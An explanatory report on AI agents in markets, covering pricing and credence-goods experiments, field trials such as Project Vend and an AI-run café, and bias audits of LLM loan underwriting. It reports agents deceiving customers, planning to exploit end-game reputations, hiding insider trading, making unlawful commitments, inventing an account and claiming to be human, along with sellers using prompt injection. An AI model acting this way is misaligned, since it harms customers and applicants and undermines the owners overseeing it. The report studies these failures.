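|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, moved steadily towards the competitive price but remained well behind the people. The two larger models showed no clear improvement. Struski and colleagues are cautious about the smallest model's success because they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes. The human figures come from a single experiment, so another group of people might have done somewhat worse.

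The models did badly mainly because they changed their prices one cent at a time. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best asking price is $3.00, the two sides need 200 one-cent moves to meet, and all the agents in a round shared only 300 turns. Agents running on GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared, so many rounds ended with profitable trades not made. Gemini's agents would close a gap of about 50 cents to get a deal. Buyers running on GPT-5.4 mini often raised a bid by more than 25 cents, which used fewer turns.

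The limit on turns therefore accounts for some of GPT-5.4's poor result. The agents' instructions mentioned a limit without giving the number, and a trader who doesn't know when the market closes can't easily judge when to stop holding out. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, but they argue that a slow market is worse while everyone waits. Their argument is fair for an auction with a closing time but weaker for a market that stays open all day.

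The first offer influenced these traders too. After one side made an offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side nearly always opened at their own limit, offering to trade for no profit, even though they could have asked for more and revised the offer later.

The result also makes high prices weaker evidence of collusion, since agents that aren't colluding may fail to reach the competitive price anyway.

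### Sellers who know more than their customers

Drivers often can't tell whether their car needed an expensive repair, or whether the garage even did it. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests how GPT-5.1 behaves as both a buyer and a seller of these services.

Four sellers compete for four customers, and each customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one. A cheap repair costs the seller $2 and solves only a small problem, while a thorough repair costs $6 and solves either. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who buys nothing gets $1.60. A seller can cheat by doing the cheap repair on a big problem or by charging the higher price for the cheap repair.

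When customers and sellers met only once, most customers stayed away. They came reliably only if the sellers had a legal duty to solve the problem or were instructed to maximise the combined payoff of both sides. Over 16 rounds, sellers lowered their prices and customers came back. The table compares those longer markets with a 2011 experiment on people that used almost the same rules. In these runs, customers couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds or see which repair they had received.

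| Sellers | Cheap repair for a big problem | Overcharging | Average price | Seller's profit per round | Customer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | $5.35 | $2.36 | $1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 62% | $4.66 | $2.04 | $1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | $3.95 | $1.31 | $2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | $4.37 | –$0.01 | $5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% | 7% | $3.43 | –$0.82 | $6.23 |

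Language models acting as sellers cheated nearly always or hardly ever, depending on one sentence in their instructions. People cheated at a rate between the two. The honest sellers made no money, so a business that instructed its agent this way would soon close. The experiment tested four instructions, but not the obvious one for a real firm, which is to make a reasonable profit without deceiving anyone.

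The default result is worrying because a firm might deploy a model without saying anything about honesty. But the experiment's instructions may partly explain the result. They called the two sides Player A and Player B, avoided moral language, and told the model to stay in character and find a strategy. A model might treat that as a game in which cheating is allowed. It could behave differently if the instructions described a garage with real customers.

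The customers' agents considered how low the price was but not what the seller stood to gain from cheating, so they kept returning to sellers that cheated them. They also tended to choose the same sellers, and a seller with any customers had about three of the four, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment.

Remedies that help people had mixed effects on the agents. Letting customers see which repair they had received raised the share of possible gains achieved in human markets from 13 to 34 per cent. In agent markets where sellers had no stated goal, the same rule reduced that share from 47 to 9 per cent. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised the four customers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated goal. When the sellers pursued their own payoff, it lowered those earnings from $160 to $55, below the $102 that the customers would have made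 by never buying anything. Existing consumer protections may therefore stop working when a marketplace opens to agents.

### Ratings and deposits

Online shops usually rely on ratings to keep sellers honest. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested ratings over ten rounds in a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. A good product costs the seller $4 to make and sells for $8, while a poor one costs $2 and sells for $3. A seller who passes off a poor product as a good one makes $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one, and the buyer finds out only after paying.

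When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every seller stated an intention to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt, and 63 per cent of the answers included a plan to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity. In practice, about 46 of 357 sales, or 13 per cent, were deceptive.

That figure is low given the incentives to cheat. Buyers had far more money than they needed to buy every product, so everything sold and bad ratings never cost sellers anything. A seller could earn $54 a round by cheating on everything, but only $16 by selling good products honestly. The experiment shows that GPT-4o sellers will sometimes cheat, but it doesn't test how well ratings work when buyers can go elsewhere.

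A deposit worked much better than ratings alone. Sellers could stake $8 on the claim that a product was good, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If a challenged claim was false, the seller lost the deposit, which turned a gain of $6 into a loss of $2. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p on average, so honesty pays better once they challenge more than one false claim in four.

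With deposits available, deceptive sales fell to 14 of 462, or 3 per cent. The sellers' total profit rose by about a third and the buyers' benefit almost doubled. Lei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which deposits reduced cheating when language-model sellers faced human buyers.

Deposits work only if someone can easily check the product after the sale. They would help a buyer whose phone has less memory than advertised, but would do little for a driver who can't tell which repair the garage carried out.

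### Misconduct under pressure for profit

Concern that pressure might lead a business agent to break rules goes back to a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, which Lei and colleagues cite. A trading agent running on GPT-4 used inside information in a simulated market and then hid the reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to do either. The experiment showed that a model could behave this way, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

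Lei and colleagues put their seller agents under pressure with messages about rising platform fees, a price war or heavy debts. When ratings were the only check on the sellers, there were 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run, compared with 46 in the runs without pressure. Only the sellers under pressure could message one another, so either the pressure or this communication might explain the drop.

Deposits almost eliminated deception when the pressure came from fees or debts. In the price war, deceptive sales averaged 8 with deposits and 10 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only five runs of each. Agents may therefore be most likely to cheat when competition is shrinking their margins, and that is also when a firm's managers are least likely to slow them down.

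Pressure had a clearer effect in the simulated metal market, where the chief executive's warning raised prices. A firm testing its own agent should probably use the same sales targets and warnings it sends to staff.

### Whether newer models have the same faults

Newer models seem to resist manipulation better. GPT-4o often sent all its payments to a seller that used prompt injection, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't. Overspending also became rarer after GPT-3.5, but o3 exceeded its budget more often than the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

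There is no similar sign that newer models are better at handling first offers. Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models in the Microsoft experiment, favored first offers as strongly as GPT-4o did. Better reasoning may not fix this, because an agent that pays as soon as an acceptable offer arrives never sees the others.

Models could become less honest as they get better at pursuing whatever goal a game rewards. GPT-4o deceived buyers in 13 per cent of sales when cheating was profitable, while GPT-5.1 cheated on almost every big problem. The two markets had different rules and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running both models in the same market would be a cheap way to find out whether GPT-5.1 is less honest.

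Simulated stakes probably matter less for software than for people, who may play carelessly when the money isn't real. A model loses nothing in either case. Outside the laboratory, however, firms write longer instructions and add spending controls, and counterparties learn from experience. Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided refining their instructions, so a firm that took more care might find that its model exceeds its budget less often. A firm facing practised sellers might get worse prices.

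Several of the research teams, including those of Bansal, Zhu and Struski, have published their code, so a firm can run much the same tests on its own agent, with its own instructions. It can repeat them whenever its supplier replaces the model.

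## Field trials of procurement agents and other agents that spend real money

Walmart has saved a little money by using software to negotiate with suppliers on contracts its buyers had no time to discuss. Language-model agents running whole shops have mostly lost money, and people have had to stop them from making commitments they had no right to make. Most of these trials cover a single shop or one group of volunteers, and the companies reporting the results often sell agents or the models behind them.

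### From request to payment

A company's purchase begins when someone asks for something, such as new shopping carts. A manager approves the request. A buyer then finds suppliers, compares their quotations, negotiates terms and sends an order. When the carts arrive, someone checks them, and the accounts department compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice before paying.

Agents can now do some of the work at nearly every step of procurement. Companies differ in who approves the result, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, software negotiates but a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart lets software settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. Such goods seem a sensible place to start, because a shop reorders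 them often and can usually correct a poor deal the next time.

### Setting up a negotiating agent

Suppose a retailer buys $100,000 of shopping carts a year from one supplier and pays each invoice after 60 days. Its buyers list the terms that the agent may change, such as the price and the payment period, and give it a way to compare offers. If the retailer borrows at 8 per cent a year, paying 30 days sooner costs it about $660 a year. A small supplier that borrows at 12 per cent would gain about $990. Any discount between those two figures leaves both sides better off, so the agent might offer faster payment in return for $800 a year off the price.

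The agent also needs a walk-away point, the worst deal it may accept. Here that could be the existing contract, since the retailer loses nothing by keeping it. If the supplier asks for something not on the list, such as a different liability clause, the agent passes the conversation to a human buyer. Pactum, which makes negotiating software, tells customers that they set the rules, thresholds and escalation before launch, and can vary the limits by region or type of purchase.

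A separate program should check the final terms of a deal, because some agents in the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues broke limits that were set only in their instructions.

### Walmart and its small suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20 per cent had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). Hiring more buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it gained, so Walmart tried Pactum's chatbot, which by then also negotiated for an electrical equipment distributor, as Fortune (2021) reported.

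The pilot covered goods and services that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and wrote the scenarios from which the developers built the chatbot's scripts. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, compared with Walmart's target of 20 per cent. Negotiations took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5 per cent of the spending it negotiated.

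Summaries of the results differ on payment terms. According to ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade event's website, Walmart gained an average of 35 extra days to pay, but in another version the average payment period rose to 35 days. For a company that borrows at 8 per cent, 35 extra days are worth almost 0.8 per cent of the price, or about half the reported saving, and the supplier bears that cost.

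It is also hard to credit the software with the full 1.5 per cent without knowing how much similar suppliers would have conceded if asked for a discount in an ordinary email. Many of them had probably never been asked before.

Roughly three-quarters of the suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. But small suppliers have a reason to speak well of a customer as large as Walmart, and these suppliers already had its business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that companies trying to win a contract often suspect the buyer of using automated negotiation only to frighten the current supplier into a lower price. Suppliers might therefore respond less favorably to automated negotiation in an open competition.

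Walmart later extended the software to transport rates and some goods for resale. Pactum, which sells the software, has claimed average savings of 3 per cent across 2,000 simultaneous negotiations, twice the pilot's figure. The MIT centre also reports that Vodafone made significant savings when partly autonomous software negotiated maintenance contracts, and that Maersk's software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The software may have learned from experience, or suppliers may concede a little more each time someone asks.

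### Project Vend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its agent much more freedom than Walmart's chatbot, which had a script and one job. For about a month in early 2025, an agent called "Claudius", based on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

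Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop and also posed as the wholesaler, without the agent knowing. The agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The first phase was a much better test of selling than of buying, because no real supplier had a chance to cheat the agent.

Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave one away. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although almost all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes but brought them back within days.

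In its strangest failure, which lasted about a day, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a supplier, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this or how the agent recovered.

In December 2025, a follow-up with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reported better results, with weeks at a loss becoming rare. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, ran the business, which had expanded to New York and London. The agent could see what each item had cost and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase.

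Anthropic also added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as manager. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. In one message it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and miscalculated the amount still to be earned by $64. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager was likely to miss whatever the shopkeeper missed. Anthropic suspects that the business improved in spite of Cash. The rule about checking before quoting seems to have helped far more than Cash did.

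Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. By the second phase, staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try both versions, and they talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

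### An office market with agents on both sides

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded with one another and nobody tried to cheat, whereas Claudius had dealt with people who enjoyed tricking it. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and a week to trade. The agents agreed on 186 sales, worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving them, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

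Unlike the others, this trial had a proper comparison. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one of them led to real exchanges. In two of the copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner 12 or 13 per cent. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Sellers and buyers lost nearly the same amount by having the weaker agent, whereas in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues a weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer.

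The owners didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A person who gets $38 for a broken bicycle has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65, but a company could find out by giving two models the same purchases and comparing the prices.

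Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. With only 69 people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

The random assignment makes the price difference believable, even though Anthropic has a commercial reason to show that its stronger model is worth paying for. The absence of trouble is weaker evidence, because the traders were colleagues who would have to see each other afterwards. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a purchase he would surely have stopped if the agent had asked him.

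### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs went on to open its own businesses. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna (which later ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6) $100,000, a company payment card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff of Andon Market in San Francisco.

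After five months, a little over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade publication's summary of press reports. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. In the spring, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reported Luna's estimate that the shop needed sales of $500 a day to break even, but actual sales averaged about $130. Rent was $7,500 a month, which over five months came to almost twice the revenue, so the shop would have lost money even if the AI had been free.

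Luna's decisions probably made the loss worse. For example, it priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the usual price was $25. But a gift shop with a human manager might also lose money in its first five months at that rent, and Andon Labs has no such shop to compare it with.

The staff also did more managing than the experiment's description suggests. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover fixed to the floor, which it had mistaken for a loose coaster.

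The café in Stockholm also opened in April 2026, under an agent called Mona. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating, but it was much worse at daily ordering. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month it spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and took in $5,700. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected to the eggs, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which they would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the eggs.

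An Andon Labs employee blamed the repeated orders on memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when records of old orders no longer fit, the agent has no record that it already bought gloves. Requiring the agent to check a stock list before ordering would be a cheaper fix than a new model, and better stock records seemed to help Claudius.

Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 anyway. Under Gemini, the café had spent about $38,000 against $9,000 of revenue, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. GPT-5.5 cut the orders, perhaps too far. In the summer Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether because the café was throwing away unsold pastries, a barista told reporters in Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). Customers who wanted lunch walked out. By November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many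 days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

Even these results flatter the agent. When Mona missed the bakery's ordering deadline, the baristas went out and bought pastries at a supermarket.

Andon Labs has its own interest in these trials. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose, and in September 2026 the company began offering other businesses the platform that runs its agents. Reports of losses and exploding eggs are poor advertising for that platform, so they are more credible than any future reports of success, although they also bring the company a great deal of publicity.

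### Bad decisions and unauthorised ones

Selling a metal cube below cost was a failure of skill, because Claudius had the right to set the price but set a bad one. An agent that agrees to an illegal contract exceeds its authority, even if the contract makes money. Better models and tools reduced failures of skill in Project Vend, but there is much less reason to expect them to eliminate failures of authority.

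During the second phase, an engineer asked Claudius to agree immediately on a price for onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Under the proposal, the engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and whichever side gained from a change in the market price would pay the other the difference. US law has banned such onion contracts since 1958, but neither agent objected, and the manager called the idea brilliant.

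| What the agent did | Who stopped it | Would a spending limit have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the onion contract | A member of staff who knew the law | Probably not, as the onions were worth only $260 |
| Offered an employee paid work as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | Another member of staff | Only if the limit covered wages |
| Announced that an employee had won election as chief executive | The people running the project | No, because it spent nothing |
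| Overlooked labour rules at Andon Market | Andon Labs, several times | No |

A newer model might recognise the onion law, but it can't work out from general knowledge whether this particular shop allows it to hire a guard. The owner has to decide that and enforce the limit in a way the agent can't bypass. Anthropic did this for purchases by giving Claudius no way to pay. That check would have come too late to prevent the onion deal, because the shop would have made its promise months before any money was due.

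Mostly, colleagues caught these failures by reading the agent's messages on Slack. Many staff in Anthropic's office understood language models and found this one entertaining. An ordinary company can't count on employees to watch its agent this closely, especially once the agent negotiates by email with suppliers who would rather not point out mistakes in their favour.

Andon Labs relied more on formal protection. People took part at every stage when its agent Luna "fired" a shop worker in August 2026, although Fortune (2026) describes the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation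 and carried it out. They could have overruled an unlawful or unethical decision, according to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by Luna can't cost them their wages.

The case is weak evidence of how an agent would treat staff if nobody prompted it. Luna was lenient for months when left alone, but that could change with the next model. etailment reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. An owner who chooses a replacement by its profits alone may get an agent that treats staff worse, even if it is better at pricing books.

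## Audits of automated underwriting

In a 2024 experiment, language models recommended refusing Black mortgage applicants more often than white applicants with identical finances. An audit of current models in September 2026 found no reliable racial difference in loan decisions, though it did not test interest rates. Both studies tested models that any company can rent, not a lender's own system. The shop agents' mistakes mostly cost their owners money, but an underwriting agent's mistakes can harm applicants, who can't see how it reached its decision.

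### From application to notice

An underwriter decides whether to lend or insure, and bases the price on the expected loss. If 3 per cent of similar borrowers default and the lender loses 60 per cent of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is 1.8 per cent of the amount lent. The interest has to cover that and the lender's costs. An insurer that expects two in every 100 similar customers to claim $20,000 each needs to charge every customer at least $400.

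The lender gathers data, such as a credit report and proof of income. A model then estimates the chance that the applicant will default. In American mortgages, credit score, income and down payment have become nearly universal indicators of risk, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024). A rule compares the estimate with a cut-off and approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a person. Finally, the lender notifies the applicant of the decision.

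Language-model agents mainly help gather data and prepare the file, while conventional models usually do the scoring. Few firms in the British survey used agents to approve outcomes for customers, but software approved loans long before language models could. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, American mortgage lenders use government-backed automated underwriting systems that don't take race into account.

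Insurers' suppliers now offer more automation. In July, hyperexponential (2026), which sells underwriting software, announced an agent that reads a broker's email, extracts the data and applies the insurer's own pricing model. The insurer can make it wait for an underwriter or let it proceed alone within set limits, which the company calls "straight-through execution". In a demonstration, it priced a business's cyber insurance in under three minutes. This shows that the software can do the work, but not that insurers let it issue policies alone. The company acknowledges that few insurers use AI in live underwriting, though it also has an interest in saying so because it claims to be first.

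Mike Maletsky, a vice president at the insurer Hiscox, describes a more cautious arrangement in which AI shows underwriters more data about a risk but the underwriters still decide (Davis, 2026, *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*).

### The 2024 mortgage audit

In a matched audit, researchers submit applications that differ only in a protected trait, such as race, and compare the outcomes. Any consistent difference must come from that trait. The method comes from studies in which researchers answered job adverts with similar résumés under different names.

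In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended a decision and an interest rate for every version.

The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. For applicants with credit scores around 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with a score in that range would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years. Similar patterns appeared across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

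They then added "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the instructions. The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell to 0.14 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but the remaining gap would still cost a borrower about $470 in the first year on the average loan, and a lender that checked only approvals would have missed it.

The experiment stated each applicant's race outright, which a lender's software would not normally do. A later set of slides, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), reports smaller gaps of 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates when only a name suggested the applicant's race. When the only clue was the applicant's city, the approval gap was too small to distinguish from chance, but a rate gap of 0.06 points remained.

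Bowen and colleagues also argue that charging Black borrowers more isn't good business, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. The evidence for similar rates is weak. They estimated that the rate was 1.1 points higher for Black borrowers, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That margin is large given that only about 10 per cent of all borrowers fell behind, so the study could have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

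### Audits of newer models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, using names to suggest race and gender. The models approved 56 per cent of the loan applications, with no reliable difference between racial groups.

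The researchers planned 36 comparisons. About two would look significant by chance at the usual significance threshold, so they applied a stricter one, and none of the 36 met it.

The 1.3-point gap from the experiment that also used names is a fairer comparison for this result than the 8.5-point gap of 2024, which makes the improvement look greater. The newer audit also didn't cover interest rates, where the earlier gap was harder to remove. It used only 12 basic loan profiles, so it provides little evidence about unusual applicants.

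When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. They also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby, so the ties between names may not mean that the models were hiding a preference. When the researchers disguised the test by also varying the applicants' qualifications or finances, only 2 per cent of the answers mentioned fairness or bias.

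No racial penalty appeared in the disguised rankings either. But the test of loan rankings was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid.

The order of the applications affected the rankings about as much as any demographic trait. A lender that asks a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the applications and repeat the request, since an applicant might otherwise lose a loan because of their position on the list.

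A model can also give fair answers while containing associations with race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found this by examining a model's internal workings as well as its decisions on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Such associations may never affect a borrower, but they are a good reason to repeat an audit whenever a lender changes the model or its instructions.

An average can hide differences too. If a model charges Black applicants 0.5 points more in half of cases and 0.5 points less in the rest, the average gap is zero, although race affected every price. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) usefully reports how often the suggested interest rate changed with race, as well as the size of the gap.

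### Equal approval rates and unequal errors

A scoring model that never receives a name or a race will pass a matched audit on those traits, because changing them doesn't alter its inputs. Its results can still differ between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that an online lender's loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower returns than its loans to other groups. This suggests that the lender charged those groups too little for their risk and others too much. A model that used race and gender could narrow the gap, but the paper notes that American law prohibits lenders from doing this.

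To find such problems, an auditor needs to know what happened to the loans and must also choose a measure of fairness. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and the lender approves 60 from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Applicants approved | 60 | 60 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 60 | 45 |
| Good borrowers refused | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
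| Approved applicants who default | 0 of 60 (0%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

The approval rates are equal, but a good borrower in group A is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group B. Group B is harmed too, because a quarter of its approved borrowers take on a loan they can't repay.

Better prediction wouldn't remove the conflict. A lender that predicted every outcome perfectly would approve 80 people in group A and 50 in group B, so its approval rates would still be far apart. When the share of people who would repay differs between groups, a lender can have equal approval rates only by making some mistakes.

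In practice, nobody can fill in the whole table, because a lender learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether refused applicants would have. The row for good borrowers who were refused, which probably matters most to applicants, is the hardest to measure.

Studies of real mortgages suggest that differences in applicants' finances explain much of the racial gap in refusals. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, the gap fell by roughly half after the researchers accounted for these differences. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* puts the remaining gap at 1 to 2 percentage points and attributes at least some of it to risks that the researchers couldn't observe directly. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) distinguishes between gaps in applicants' finances and bias that a model learns from past decisions. Changing the model can help with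 the learned bias, but the financial gaps may need policies outside lending.

### Human review in practice

Companies often answer concerns about automated decisions by saying that a person reviews them. The best-known evidence against relying on such review comes from health insurance claims. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in its claims system. Cigna denied this account of its reviews. The system followed fixed rules and contained no language model, so the case is evidence about how people review software's decisions, not about AI.

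The share of recommendations a reviewer accepts is weak evidence of how carefully they check them. A reviewer who accepts 99 per cent may be checking an excellent system carefully or not reading anything. A firm could find out by hiding, say, 100 wrong recommendations among 10,000 cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. A careful reviewer would catch most of them.

Reviewers also need to be fairer or more accurate than the software they correct. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when the same loan officer handled both. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders may use automation for different kinds of applicants, so this doesn't prove that automation caused either difference. But the result is a reason to audit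 the final decision as well as the software's recommendation.

### Duties to applicants

Most of the new rules for automated underwriting had not taken effect by December 2026.

| Rules | Decisions covered | Main protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | Lending | Reasons for a refusal | In force |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Lending, insurance and other services | Notice, data correction, human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
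| California's privacy regulations | Lending and other services, but not insurance | Notice, with an opt-out or human appeal | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Individuals' credit, life and health insurance | Risk controls, records, human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

Federal law requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific reasons or explains how to get them. The lender can calculate which inputs most lowered a conventional credit score, but the reasons a language model generates for its decision may be inaccurate.

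Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a plain-language explanation of the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than default to the software's output. A 1.2-second review would surely not meet these requirements. But the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that Colorado adopted in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). An applicant may therefore get a clear explanation without anyone checking whether similar applicants from another group fared better.

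California's rules cover only software that makes a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A lender can avoid them by having a qualified person analyse the software's output and make the decision, but Colorado's law can still apply if the software materially influences that person.

Such influence is hard to prove because a reviewer may agree with a score for independent reasons. Colorado's draft rules of August would presume influence when the reviewer saw the score and the outcome matched it. Firms might then have to keep evidence of independent judgment, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). That would create paperwork, but without the presumption a firm could avoid the law by having someone click "approve".

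Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that a revised draft followed in October, while a lawsuit involving the AI company xAI left enforcement uncertain. The US Chamber of Commerce wants a narrower presumption and at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. State officials have promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The Chamber reasonably objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement.

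American insurers also answer to state insurance regulators. Many states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy.

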